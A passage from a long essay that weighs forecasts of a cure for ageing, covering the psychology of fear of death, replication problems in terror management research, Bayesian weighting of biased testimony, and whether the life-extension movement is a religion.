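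Nobody seems to have run the test on forecasts about ageing, where the law should be strongest because the forecaster's own life is at stake. The best-known optimists fit it. Kass would have been 61 at the date he forecast, and Fossel 67. De Grey will be 73 at his date, 2036, and Kurzweil will be 84 at his, 2032. But people remember these four partly because they offered hope to the living. The RAND panel does not fit, since an expert who was 45 in 1964 would have been 101 in 2020, the earliest year in which the panel's median could fall.

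Even a clear pattern could have more than one cause. A forecaster may choose a date because she wants to live, or may publish a forecast only when the date is near enough to affect her. And if she has evidence for a fixed date, such as 2045, the years remaining will shrink as she gets older, even without wishful thinking.

### Forecasts that are still open

Two scientists have bet on how long people can live. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and each put $150 into an investment fund, then added another $150 in 2016. Austad's heirs will collect the money in 2150 if by then at least one person has a documented age of 150 and can still hold a conversation. Otherwise it goes to Olshansky's heirs. The two originally hoped the fund would grow to about $500 million, which would take a return of nearly 10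 per cent a year for 150 years. At 7 per cent, their first $300 would grow to less than $8 million.

It is too early to tell which man is right. The oldest people alive are under 120, so Austad cannot win before the late 2050s, and Olshansky cannot win until 2150. Austad is relying on new treatments, because if half of the people over 110 went on dying each year, a person of 110 would have about a one in a trillion (1 in 2⁴⁰) chance of reaching 150. But he needs only one person born by 2000 to reach that age, so he could win even if medicine never stops ageing and slows it for very few people. An even-money bet shows only that each man thinks he is more likely to be right than wrong.

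Group forecasts have the same problem of distant dates. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has asked whether anyone born before 2001 will live to 150. Forecasters usually earn trust by doing well on questions that close within a few years, but they have no such record on questions that may stay open for more than a century. Respondents to the 2022 conference survey disagreed about a forecast that can be checked sooner, that average lifespan in developed countries would rise by ten years by 2042. To stay on course, average lifespan would have had to rise by a year between 2022 and 2024, but Japanese women's life expectancy hardly changed in those two years.

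A much earlier test is due in 2030. Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur, has set up a prize of up to $81 million for a treatment that makes people's muscles, brains and immune systems perform as if they were 20 years younger. Friend reports that teams must show this in a one-year trial of healthy people aged 50 to 80. Jamie Justice, the scientist who runs the prize, told Diamandis that a gain of ten years in one of the three areas felt possible but that ten in all three felt "crazy". Diamandis took this as a reason to ask for 20. A winning treatment would restore more function to ageing people than any has so far, though the trial would not show that it helps anyone live longer.

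## Does fear of death explain the belief, and would that count against it?

Several of the best-known optimists have forecast a cure, or escape velocity, within their own expected lifetimes. One obvious explanation is that they are afraid of dying. Malthus said much the same of Condorcet and Godwin, but his only evidence was their books. Since the 1980s, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how thoughts of death affect what people believe, and a few concern life extension.

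### Terror management theory

The experiments grew out of the work of the American anthropologist Ernest Becker. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), Becker argued that people cannot bear constant awareness of their own mortality, and that their cultures give them ways to deny it. The American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed this idea into terror management theory.

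According to the theory, people control their fear of death with beliefs that promise immortality. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes two kinds. Literal immortality means that life continues after death, for instance in heaven or through reincarnation. Symbolic immortality comes from contributing to something that will outlast the individual, such as a family or a nation. A cure for ageing doesn't quite fit either kind, because it would postpone death without abolishing it. But for someone with no religion, it may be the closest thing to literal immortality available.

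The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will cling harder to the beliefs that protect them. In a typical experiment, some participants write about what will happen to them as they die, and others write about dental pain or watching television. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, everyone rates an essay that criticises their country. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites a review of 277 experiments on the theory that found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder of death and the response. With an effect that large, the average person who had written about death would defend their own side more strongly than about 77 per cent of the comparison group.

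### Experiments on life extension and science

Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, tested whether thoughts of death make people favour life extension. Among less religious participants, both a reminder of death and an essay calling indefinite life extension plausible reduced belief in an afterlife and increased support for life extension. These participants seemed to be replacing one hope with the other. More religious people did not respond this way, so even if the result is sound, fear of death doesn't push everyone towards life extension.

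If hope of a cure works as a religious belief is supposed to, it should also reduce thoughts of death. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, had 110 American students write about their own deaths and then read an article about life extension, the afterlife or teleportation. The students then filled in the missing letters of 20 words, six of which could become words about death, such as "coff" followed by two blanks, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Men who had read about life extension produced 1.58 death words on average, compared with 2.13 for teleportation and 2.65 for the afterlife.

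According to the abstract, reading about life extension reduced men's thoughts of death compared with the control condition. But the difference between the life-extension article and the neutral one, about teleportation, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Only the difference from the afterlife article was significant, and an article about the afterlife may itself make people think of death. The study included only 34 men, about 11 per article. Women showed no significant differences, and religious belief did not alter the effect, although the researchers had expected it to.

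Belief in a cure also depends on confidence in science, which may itself be comforting. In *Scientific faith* (2013), Farias, Newheiser and colleagues asked 100 rowers how far they agreed with statements such as "All the tasks human beings face are soluble by science." The 52 rowers who were about to race averaged 4.03 on a six-point scale, while the 48 at a training session averaged 3.54, a medium-sized difference of 0.57 standard deviations. In a second experiment, 31 people wrote about their own deaths and 29 about dental pain. Those who wrote about death scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher. Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues had already reported that people defended belief in human progress more strongly when they felt threatened.

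Neither belief amounts to expecting a cure. Farias and colleagues point out that a person can trust science and still be deeply pessimistic about the future. They did not test whether belief in science calms people, but two of them did so later, and PsyPost's *Reflecting on religious and scientific beliefs does not appear to buffer against stress* reports that thinking about God or science did not reduce people's acute stress. Optimism may matter more than trust. *Dare to know! The existential costs of a faith in science* (2025), based on 1,001 American adults and science and technology workers, found that people who were optimistic about science tended to find more meaning in life, while those with a more dogmatic faith in it tended to find less. This is a correlation, and people who already find life meaningful may be more optimistic about everything.

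### Do the experiments hold up?

Most of these experiments rely on the effect of reminding people of death, and large attempts to reproduce that effect have mostly failed. In the biggest, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants between them repeated a well-known experiment from 1994. In the original, Americans who imagined their own deaths became more pro-American than those who imagined watching television. This time the difference was only 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The effect did not appear even in the laboratories that followed advice from experts on the theory.

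Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied that the team had not followed its published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed 45 versions of the data, each with a different rule about whom to include. Only two versions favoured the effect, and only weakly, with results 1.5 and 1.7 times as likely if the effect existed as if it didn't. With nearly everyone included, the results were about ten times as likely if there was no effect. Pyszczynski and his colleagues' selection kept at most 699 people, too few to settle whether the effect exists.

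Treger and colleagues also failed to find the effect in any of five studies meant to build on it. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 and 784 participants.

The most likely reason so many earlier experiments succeeded is that researchers seldom published the ones that didn't. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of the effects are real but that many individual findings may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, half the earlier estimate. The average study had about 28 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), written by a critic of the theory, argues that all the results in the literature except 15 unusually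 strong ones could be false positives.

Reminders of death do at least make people think about death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Registered Replication Report*, with about 3,400 participants in 22 laboratories. On a word-completion task like the one Lifshin and colleagues used, people who had written about their own deaths produced 0.17 more death words than those who had written about dental pain. It is hard to believe that reading an article about life extension removes half a death word, as the men's averages suggest, when writing about one's own death adds only 0.17.

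Becker may still be right, since a few minutes of writing about death is a poor substitute for a lifelong fear of it. But a critic who says psychologists have shown that belief in a cure is a defence against the fear of death is relying on small studies of an effect that larger studies rarely find. The believers' own statements are better evidence, since many of them say openly that they don't want to die.

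### Wanting a cure and expecting one

Another limitation of the experiments on life extension is that they measured whether people supported it, which is closer to wanting it than to expecting it, and the two can differ. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 38 per cent of Americans said they would want treatments that let them live to at least 120, and 56 per cent said they wouldn't. Only about a quarter thought the average American would live that long by 2050. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* concerns how long people expect to live, not what they expect medicine to achieve.

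Anyone who accuses believers of wishful thinking therefore needs evidence that wanting something makes people think it more likely. Some evidence exists, but the effect is less dependable than most people assume. In the classic experiments, participants know what share of a pack of cards is marked and guess whether the next card will be marked. They say yes more often if a marked card would win them money than if it would lose them money. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this research in 2007 and found that the effect was fairly consistent for yes-or-no guesses about cards but much weaker when people had to estimate a probability. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu had earlier looked for wishful thinking in probability estimates, found very little, and called the effect "elusive".

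Wishes seem to influence expectations more outside the laboratory. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent studied surveys from the eight American presidential elections between 1952 and 1980, and found that for every person who expected their preferred candidate to lose, about four expected a win. In an evenly divided country, that would mean 80 per cent of each side expecting victory. But hope may not be the only cause, because voters also tend to have friends who vote as they do and to read newspapers that agree with them, so the evidence they see is lopsided.

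Martin's 90 per cent estimate could come from hope or from ordinary mistakes in reasoning. He wants a cure very much, and nobody knows the true odds, so hope can influence his estimate more than it could with a pack of cards, where the odds are known. But someone with no fear of death could reach the same figure by reading only optimists, or by forgetting that a cure depends on several things going right in turn.

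### Do sceptics have motives too?

Fear could equally lead people to dismiss a cure. In 2004 de Grey accused humanity of a "desperate determination to close its eyes" to the prospect of defeating ageing. He thought people were afraid of getting their hopes up and being disappointed. People who are sure they will grow old and die also have a reason to decide that a longer life would be tedious, much as the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

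De Grey expected this denial to collapse once researchers had tripled the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice. He predicted "pandemonium" as people realised that a cure might arrive in time for them. But people who doubted a cure until they saw such mice would be right to change their minds in response to the evidence. His prediction fits people waiting for better evidence at least as well as it fits people in denial.

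Becker's theory doesn't help to decide between the two diagnoses, because it would explain both believing in a cure and refusing to think about ageing at all. Either could be a way of denying death, so the theory can't show which is a mistake.

Scientists may also have professional reasons for caution. Many researchers on ageing say they want to extend healthspan, the years people live in good health, but not lifespan. *Against "Extending Healthspan but Not Lifespan" as a Goal for Biogerontology* (2025) argues that this is as strange as a cancer specialist saying the same thing, since a treatment that prevents disease often saves lives too. The paper suggests that some researchers fear being confused with people who sell fake cures, or being blamed for overpopulation. Others may want to fit in with better-funded branches of medicine.

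These are guesses about motives, not based on interviews or surveys. They also concern what researchers say they are aiming for, not what they expect to happen. The paper's authors could have a motive too, since LongeCity, a group that promotes life extension, helped fund the work. This makes it more persuasive when they admit to seeing "little sign" that treatments with large effects on human lifespan will appear any time soon.

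In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which is a preference for things as they are merely because they are that way. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, and also bad to reduce it, should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in intelligence, but the test works for lifespan too. Most people who object to living to 150 don't think it would be better to die at 40, so they need a reason for thinking that about 80 is best.

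People who oppose both longer and shorter lives may have a reason. Careers, pensions and families have adapted to lives of about the present length, so a change in either direction would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord devised a second version of their reversal test to answer this kind of reply, and it can be adapted to ageing. Suppose pollution is about to take 20 years off everybody's life, and doctors find a treatment that adds 20 years, so lifespans stay the same. Decades later the pollution clears. If people kept taking the treatment, they would now live to about 100. Anyone who thinks they should keep taking it, despite the disruption, will find it hard to explain why adding 20 years today would be wrong.

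The reversal test is about whether longer lives would be good, so it doesn't directly test whether they are coming. A person could fail it badly and still be right that nobody will stop ageing by 2045. It is most useful with sceptics who switch between saying that a cure won't happen and that it would be terrible if it did, because their dislike of the idea may lead them to underestimate its chances. Such a sceptic could ask herself what chance she would give an equally difficult project that she had no feelings about.

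### Does a bad motive make a belief unjustified?

Critics who trace belief in a cure to fear of death usually mean this as an objection. They are making a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Applied to Martin, the argument is:

1. Martin believes in a cure because he is afraid of dying.
2. He would be just as afraid if no cure were coming.
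3. His belief therefore has no connection with whether a cure is coming, so it is unjustified.

The second step is surely correct, but the conclusion follows only if fear is the sole cause of his belief. If Martin also has evidence that would look different if a cure were impossible, the argument removes only the confidence that fear has added. Suppose his evidence supports a credence of 0.12, but fear has raised his to 0.9. Once he accepts the criticism, he should lower it to 0.12, not to zero, since even what Freud called an illusion can come true. A sceptic whose credence is too low because she dreads disappointment should likewise raise it to what the evidence supports.

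The results of a well-run trial do not depend on the researchers' motives. Mice in three laboratories lived longer on rapamycin, and that finding stands whether or not the researchers were afraid of dying. Motives can still influence which experiments researchers choose, when they stop collecting data and which results they publish. The history of terror management theory shows the risk, because hundreds of published successes gave far too favourable a picture of the effect. A reader who suspects enthusiasts of bias should therefore check whether they assigned treatments at random, published their plans in advance and reported all their results, and should give evidence that passes these checks the same weight whoever produced it.

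### When the evidence is somebody's word

Most people never look at trial data and rely on what others tell them. In that case a speaker's motives matter a great deal, because a listener needs to know how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose the listener's credence in a cure by some date is *p*. The speaker would predict a cure with chance *h* if one were coming, and with chance *f* if it weren't. After hearing the prediction, the listener's credence should be

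p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 0.10 chance that a cure is coming, and then hears an enthusiast predict one. The enthusiast had a 0.9 chance of predicting a cure if one is coming and a 0.8 chance if not. In 100 such situations, a cure is coming in 10, and the enthusiast predicts it in 9 of them. He also predicts a cure in 72 of the other 90. Only 9 of his 81 predictions are right, so the listener's credence should rise from 0.10 to about 0.11.

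A more careful speaker might predict a cure with probability 0.6 if one were coming and 0.1 if not. She would make 6 correct predictions and 9 false ones, so her prediction of a cure should raise the listener's credence to 0.40. She misses four of the ten cures, while the enthusiast misses only one, but her prediction is much more informative because she seldom predicts a cure when none is coming.

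Agreement among many enthusiasts is weaker evidence than it might seem. If ten of them independently predicted a cure, the listener's credence should rise to about 0.27. In practice they read one another's books and go to the same conferences, so it should rise less than that.

An enthusiast's doubts are more informative than his predictions. If the same enthusiast said that no cure was coming, the listener's credence should fall from 0.10 to about 0.05. The reverse is true of a committed sceptic. Suppose the probability that she dismisses a cure is 0.95 if none is coming and 0.85 if one is. Her dismissal should lower the listener's credence only from 0.10 to 0.09, but a prediction of a cure should raise it to 0.25. This is why Olshansky's statement that ageing is modifiable is stronger evidence than the same statement from de Grey.

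All of these probabilities are invented, and a listener who disliked a speaker could choose figures that made anything the speaker said worthless. The speaker's past predictions are a better guide than speculation about his fear of death. Someone who has predicted several cures that never came has shown that he makes such predictions even when they are false, whether from fear, for money or out of habit.

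Martin can apply the same reasoning to his own feelings. If he would feel certain of a cure whether or not one was coming, his certainty is hardly any evidence for it, and he should ask what other evidence he has.

If optimists give a confident date for a cure for ageing without supporting it, evidence that they fear death can justify giving that date little weight. Evidence that sceptics fear disappointment or worry about their reputations can likewise justify giving little weight to a bare assertion that ageing will never be cured. But neither side's motives affect how slowly naked mole-rats age, whether reprogramming will restore anyone's sight, how close escape velocity is, or which drugs disappointed in human trials.

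## Is the life-extension movement a religion, and does the likeness matter?

Some critics focus on what believers do together more than on their individual fears. They point to meetings, prophets and a promised day of rescue, and conclude that the movement is a religion in all but name. They usually mean transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing. Many scientists who study ageing want nothing to do with transhumanism, but several of the best-known optimists, including Kurzweil, belong to it.

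### The case that it is a religion

Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) gives one of the fullest versions of this case in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*. She begins with the English biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name in 1957. Thirty years earlier he had called for a "religion without revelation", in which people would take charge of their own evolution. Tirosh-Samuelson thinks today's transhumanists have built something like it. They want to rise above the human condition, they have authoritative texts and leaders, and they expect history to end in a great transformation. They rely on technology where religious people rely on prayer, ritual and moral discipline. By "secularist faith" she therefore means a faith that descends from religion and also serves the same functions.

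Whether the life-extension movement is a religion depends largely on how one defines religion. Tirosh-Samuelson lists the features that scholars generally look for, such as supernatural beings, rituals, prayer and a moral code. But she mostly finds other likenesses, including a wish to end poverty and sickness and a belief that the future will be better than the past. Many political parties share both. She also predicts that transhumanism will eventually develop its own rituals, which suggests that she could find few in 2012.

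She divides the movement into two strands. People in the first, which she calls "straightforwardly secular", want to improve bodies and minds with drugs, gene therapy and treatments for ageing. Those in the second expect people to copy their minds into computers and live there forever, and this is where she finds most of the religious themes. By her account, the hope of curing ageing therefore belongs mainly to the secular strand, although she later calls the whole movement a faith.

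Horváth and Lovász (2026) report in *Transhumanist Religious Experience* that the philosopher Boris Rähme similarly distinguishes "moderate" from "profuse" transhumanism. Rähme concludes that transhumanism is an ideology, because most transhumanists don't believe in anything supernatural. Horváth and Lovász think that he and Tirosh-Samuelson both neglect what believers feel. They turn to William James, who held that mystical experiences are hard to put into words, seem to reveal some truth, pass quickly, and are outside people's control.

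Horváth and Lovász's main example is a member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association who had a dangerous childbirth. "The machines brought my son life," she recalled. "The machines brought me life." They see all the marks of a religious experience in her gratitude. But she already belonged to a religion, and a patient who had never heard of transhumanism might feel the same about an incubator. Her story shows that technology can prompt religious feelings, but not that people who expect a cure for ageing usually have them.

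The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among Americans who hope to live forever. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he argues that their hopes come from tensions in secular life. Secular people learn to accept that death is final, but they also expect doctors to fight every cause of it. They don't believe in a soul that outlives the body, so anyone who wants to go on living must preserve the body or find another physical home for the mind. If Farman is right, people could want a cure for death without having inherited the wish from Christianity.

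### How close are the likenesses?

The life-extension movement most obviously resembles a religion in its promise of deliverance from death, and the Church of Perpetual Life makes that promise openly. Two promoters of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, founded the church in Hollywood, Florida, in 2013. They paid $880,000 for a former Baptist church, according to New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Bill Faloon and Saul Kent, Major Figures in Cryonics Movement*. Live Forever Club's *Church Of Perpetual Life* lists the church's stated purposes, which include teaching "the Creator's plan" that humanity achieve much longer healthy lives. The church's prophet is Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who believed that God wanted people to raise the dead through science.

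A cure for ageing would offer much less than the eternal life Christians believe in, because people who never aged would still die in accidents. It would also do nothing for those already dead, which is why the life-extension church adds cryonics and the hope of resurrection.

Many religions also teach that history is heading for a turning point. Transhumanists often expect a "Singularity", when machines begin to improve themselves and progress becomes explosive. Escape velocity would be a turning point too, since only people who lived to see it could go on living. The Gospel Coalition, a Christian website, mocks the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson for believing that he is ushering in a new "eschaton", or final age.

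But medicine has had real turning points. Elizabeth Hughes, an American girl, developed diabetes in 1919, when the disease usually killed children within a year or two. She stayed alive on a near-starvation diet until she could get insulin in 1922, and lived to 73. Her doctors could not have known that insulin would arrive in time, but anyone who predicted it would have been right, even though the prediction would have sounded like a story of salvation.

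The movement also has rituals, though they are fairly thin. Motherboard's *The Transhumanist Church That Has Faith in Technology* (2014) describes a ceremony at the Church of Perpetual Life, the Remembrance of the Resurrectables, where members lit candles for people whose bodies had been frozen. The reporter thought it looked like a cross between a small church service and a dull business event with many slides.

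Johnson has gone further in borrowing the form of a religion. He sold his payments company for $800 million and now spends about $2 million a year trying to stay young. In March 2025 he posted, "Dear humanity, I am building a religion" (quoted in Waite, 2025, *Don't Die*). Religion Watch's *On/File* reports that the religion, also called Don't Die, will have opening rituals, mantras and sessions in which people apologise to their bodies for harmful habits. In an interview quoted in BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever*, Johnson said he was "playing with the idea that the body is God" and trying out weekly groups of eight to 12 people.

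Don't Die makes few of the demands that religions usually make. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Just being well is not enough* (2025) reports that Johnson told guests at a meeting in Miami that they could be "Catholic Don't Die" or "Jewish Don't Die". About a thousand people paid $349 each to attend. They could join a morning rave, have their blood tested or pay a company to store their stem cells, so the event was at least as much a trade fair as a religious service.

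Some believers value community for practical reasons. Neal Van de Ree, who led services at the Church of Perpetual Life, told Motherboard that people in churches and large families tend to live longer because others look after them, so anyone who hopes to see a cure should want that support too. In 2014 he put the church's membership at about 500, including people who watched online. The church says on its events page that its building comfortably seats about 170, but it held its April 2026 meeting only online.

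A sense of moral duty is strongest among the Vitalists, a movement that two entrepreneurs, Adam Gries and Nathan Cheng, launched in 2023. Gries told MIT Technology Review that death is "wrong for all people" (*Meet the Vitalists*). He opened a Vitalist conference in 2026 by asking, "Are we just going to give up and die like every other generation?" (STAT, *Are we just going to give up and die*). According to VitaDAO, which was considering becoming a Vitalist organisation, the movement wants the world to spend 1 per cent of its income on fighting ageing and death. That would be more than $1 trillion a year. Johnson also uses moral language. Dazed reports that he calls any habit of his own that brings death closer "an act of violence".

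The Vitalists even have something like a creed. In *The Vitalist Declaration*, they affirm that death is "humanity's core problem", that ending ageing is "scientifically plausible", and that humanity should pay for the work. They also promise to support it and to "carry the message against aging and death". Most of this is about values and commitments. The only scientific forecast is close to the possibility claim and has no date, so a person could sign the declaration and still think a cure by 2045 very unlikely.

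Critics who dismiss a movement because it resembles a religion still have to say what is wrong with its beliefs. Campaigners against slavery also held meetings, made pledges and believed they had a moral duty to spread their message. A writer in The New Atlantis recalls meeting people who thought environmentalism was a religion and "for that reason alone deeply problematic".

### What transhumanists reply

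Most transhumanists deny that they have a religion. The philosopher Max More, who set out many of the movement's early principles, wrote in 1990 that transhumanists value life in this world over a supernatural afterlife. Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, says transhumanists hope to reach their goals through science, technology and "other rational means". The association called transhumanism "a philosophical and cultural movement, not a religion", in a statement quoted in *Transcending the Animal* (Hopkins, 2005).

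Hopkins, also a philosopher, grants the critics more. He says that some people are content with the idea that humans are just clever animals that die, some learn to cope with it, some hope there is more to life, and some work to become something more. He puts both religious believers and transhumanists in the last group, and thinks they have more in common with each other than with contented humanists. But he concludes that transhumanism is not best understood as a religion, because two movements can want the same thing and still be different.

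Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, is less conciliatory. He grants that transhumanists and religious believers both want infinite life and bliss, but contrasts people who imagine "a mansion in the sky" with people who plan to build a heaven on earth. This difference in method is real, and it lets outsiders check whether transhumanists are making progress. Transhumanists may still fail, as alchemists did even though they too worked in laboratories.

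Transhumanists say that they have no god, no revelation and no fixed doctrine. Their practice mostly supports the first claim, although the Church of Perpetual Life has a Creator and Mormon transhumanists believe in God. Most transhumanists also don't treat any text as revealed, though they sometimes borrow the language of revelation. Gries said of the view that death is humanity's core problem, "So it was, and so it has continued, as it was foretold," but he gave no sign of thinking that anyone had literally foretold it.

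Their record on changing their minds is mixed. The Vitalists wanted up to 10,000 supporters to move to Rhode Island and influence its elections. When too few were willing, Gries and Cheng began to rethink the plan, and they have since helped shape laws on experimental treatments elsewhere. They also welcome scientists who disagree. Eric Verdin, who runs a leading institute for research on ageing, had agreed to speak at their 2025 summit despite having "very different ideas in terms of what's doable".

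Neither example shows that Vitalists would become less confident of a cure if the science went badly. Changing tactics is easier than admitting that the goal is further away than expected. Kurzweil has moved his date for escape velocity from 2029 to 2032 without sounding less sure of it.

Van de Ree, who led an actual church, was more candid. He called his belief a faith because "there's no proof in today's technology" that anyone will be able to extend life indefinitely. A movement can take a religious form without being overconfident, and people who avoid all religious language can stray further from the evidence.

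### What Christian critics object to

Christian critics seldom object to the wish to escape death, since they share it. Christ and Pop Culture's *A Religion without a Soul* says that even those who believe death leads to God don't usually think it good in itself, in response to Andrew Steele's remark that people have come to think of death as "somehow good". These critics object instead to life-extensionists putting their hope in technology. Goins-Phillips, a presenter at the Christian broadcaster CBN, says immortality is "something we receive as a gift" and cannot come from a laboratory. A writer in Christianity Today (2025) says our bodies are temples and "not machines to be optimized".

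A Christian could accept both objections and still expect medicine to stop ageing. Labrecque (2010), in *In Saecula Saeculorum*, explains that Catholic doctrine places immortality beyond this life, and that the Church had not ruled on whether people may greatly lengthen this one. In his Easter homily that year, Pope Benedict XVI asked his listeners to suppose that medicine could postpone death for several hundred years, and warned that humanity would grow extraordinarily old and leave no room for the young. He gave a reason to doubt that a cure would be good, while assuming that one might be possible.

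A Christian critic who says that technology will never defeat death may mean bodily death or separation from God. If the critic means separation from God, no success or failure in biology could refute or support the claim.

### Is progress a Christian idea?

The claim that hope of a cure comes from religion is part of a wider dispute about belief in progress. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern people took the idea of progress from Christianity. He thought the ancient Greeks saw history as moving in cycles, while Jews and Christians saw it as a single story leading to salvation. In his account, Enlightenment writers, including Condorcet, kept this story but removed God from it. Löwith thought this left them with a hope they could not justify, because events alone don't show that history is moving toward a goal.

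Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that a critic who calls an idea secularised must show that it is the same idea and that it originally belonged to Christianity. He thought belief in progress fails this test, because Christians expected God to end history from outside, while believers in progress expect the future to grow out of what people are already doing.

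Blumenberg also thought modern people had their own reasons to believe in progress. Astronomers, for example, had learned that some questions could be answered only by comparing observations made centuries apart, so they came to see knowledge as something that grows over many lifetimes. But he granted that Christianity had some influence, because it had taught people to ask what the whole of history is for. When they stopped accepting the Christian answer, they kept the question and stretched the idea of progress to answer it.

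Early hopes of defeating ageing support Blumenberg to some extent. In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes wrote that people might escape even the weakness of old age if they knew enough about its causes. He argued that doctors knew almost nothing compared with what remained to be discovered. That was true, and a fair reason to expect medicine to improve, though not to expect a cure for ageing.

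Löwith's account fits some of Kurzweil's larger claims better. Tirosh-Samuelson describes Kurzweil's view that the universe is becoming conscious of itself through human beings, and that the minds they create will one day fill it. No drug trial could support that view. It is a claim about the purpose of history, and it looks much more like a religious belief than a medical forecast.

Both accounts can therefore be partly right. A researcher who expects the next drug to lengthen the lives of mice more than rapamycin did is extrapolating from experiments. Someone who thinks all of history has been leading up to escape velocity is making a much bigger claim, and the form of that claim may well come from Christianity.

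### Would a religious origin make the belief unfounded?

Suppose Löwith is completely right, and nobody would have hoped for a cure if Christians had not first hoped for eternal life. Concluding that no cure is coming would still be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Tirosh-Samuelson notes that Fedorov inspired several leading figures in Russian space exploration, and the religious source of that inspiration did not stop their rockets from flying.

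Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, argues that the movement is Christian ideology surviving in a scientific form. He compares it to political sovereignty, an idea that people first applied to God, then to kings who claimed to rule by God's will, and finally to the people. The comparison also shows that an idea's origins prove little, since few people would give up democracy on learning that popular sovereignty had religious roots. Sherbert himself says that he is not asking whether transhumanists' predictions are feasible.

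James made the same objection to writers who dismissed the visions of saints as symptoms of nervous illness. He remarked that nobody tries to refute a scientific theory by showing that its author was neurotic. Critics should not dismiss de Grey's proposals for resembling a religion, any more than they should dismiss a biologist's results because the biologist goes to church.

A belief's origin does matter when nothing else supports the belief. Suppose a man believes that a locked box contains a diamond only because his grandfather said so. He then learns that his grandfather never saw inside it. The box may still contain a diamond, but he no longer has any reason to think so. If he had also X-rayed the box and seen a small hard object, he would still have some evidence.

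People can test their belief in a cure in the same way, by setting aside everything they have inherited and seeing what support is left. The claim that ageing can be greatly slowed survives quite well, because naked mole-rats and long-lived mice are evidence for it whatever anyone hopes. The claim that a cure will come by 2045 has only the support that the pace of research gives it. The conviction that a cure *must* come, because history is on its side, has no support left. If some of Martin's 90 per cent comes from that conviction, he should lower the figure accordingly.

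### Which likenesses affect the forecast?

A likeness to religion matters to the forecast if it makes believers less responsive to evidence. Postponed dates are the clearest case. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by March 1844, and his followers later settled on 22 October of that year. When nothing happened, many gave up the belief. Others decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. Kurzweil's forecast for 2032 is better than that claim because everyone could see it fail, at least if he means it to apply to whole populations.

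Whether postponing the predicted date of a cure is a sign of faith depends partly on how confident the earlier predictions were. Suppose a group gives an 80 per cent chance of a cure within ten years, and repeats that figure after each decade without one. If the figure had been right each time, the chance of three failures in a row would have been 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 in 100, so after 30 years the group should have concluded that its forecasting method was bad. A group that said 20 per cent each time would have had about an even chance of three failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51), so it could reasonably name another date.

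Moral duty matters too, because people who have promised to "carry the message" have a reason to sound hopeful regardless of the latest trial results. The ritual of apologising to one's body for late nights and junk food also matters, because it makes it easy to blame an early death on the dead person's lapses.

Meetings, candles and a phoenix on the wall have no bearing on whether ageing can be stopped. A weekly group could even improve its members' judgement if they wrote down their forecasts, invited critics and checked each year who had been right. It would harm their judgement if members lost friends for expressing doubts. If Martin joined such a group, how the others reacted when he told them he had lowered his estimate would matter much more than whether they chanted.

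## How should a person act on an uncertain chance of a cure?

Even if Martin lowers his credence from 0.9 to 0.12, he still has to decide whether to restart his pension payments, how carefully to look after his health, and whether to give money to research. He can make these decisions sensibly, and go on hoping for a cure, without believing that one will come by 2045.

### Hoping and expecting

To expect something is to think it likely, but hoping for it requires much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard account of hope, in which a person hopes for something if she wants it and thinks it possible but not certain. Almost all versions allow the chance to be extremely small.

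Many philosophers think hope involves more than wanting something and believing it is possible. In *The value of hope*, Bovens (1999) imagines a guest who arrives late at a party and asks the host whether he had been hoping she would come. He would have liked her to come and knew she might, but he hadn't thought about her, so he can't honestly say yes. Bovens concludes that people who hope for something also picture it. He thinks this can be worth doing even when they can't affect the outcome, because it is pleasant, it shows them what they care about, and thinking about another person's wellbeing is part of loving them. A woman who imagines her elderly father healthy again gains these benefits even if a cure is unlikely.

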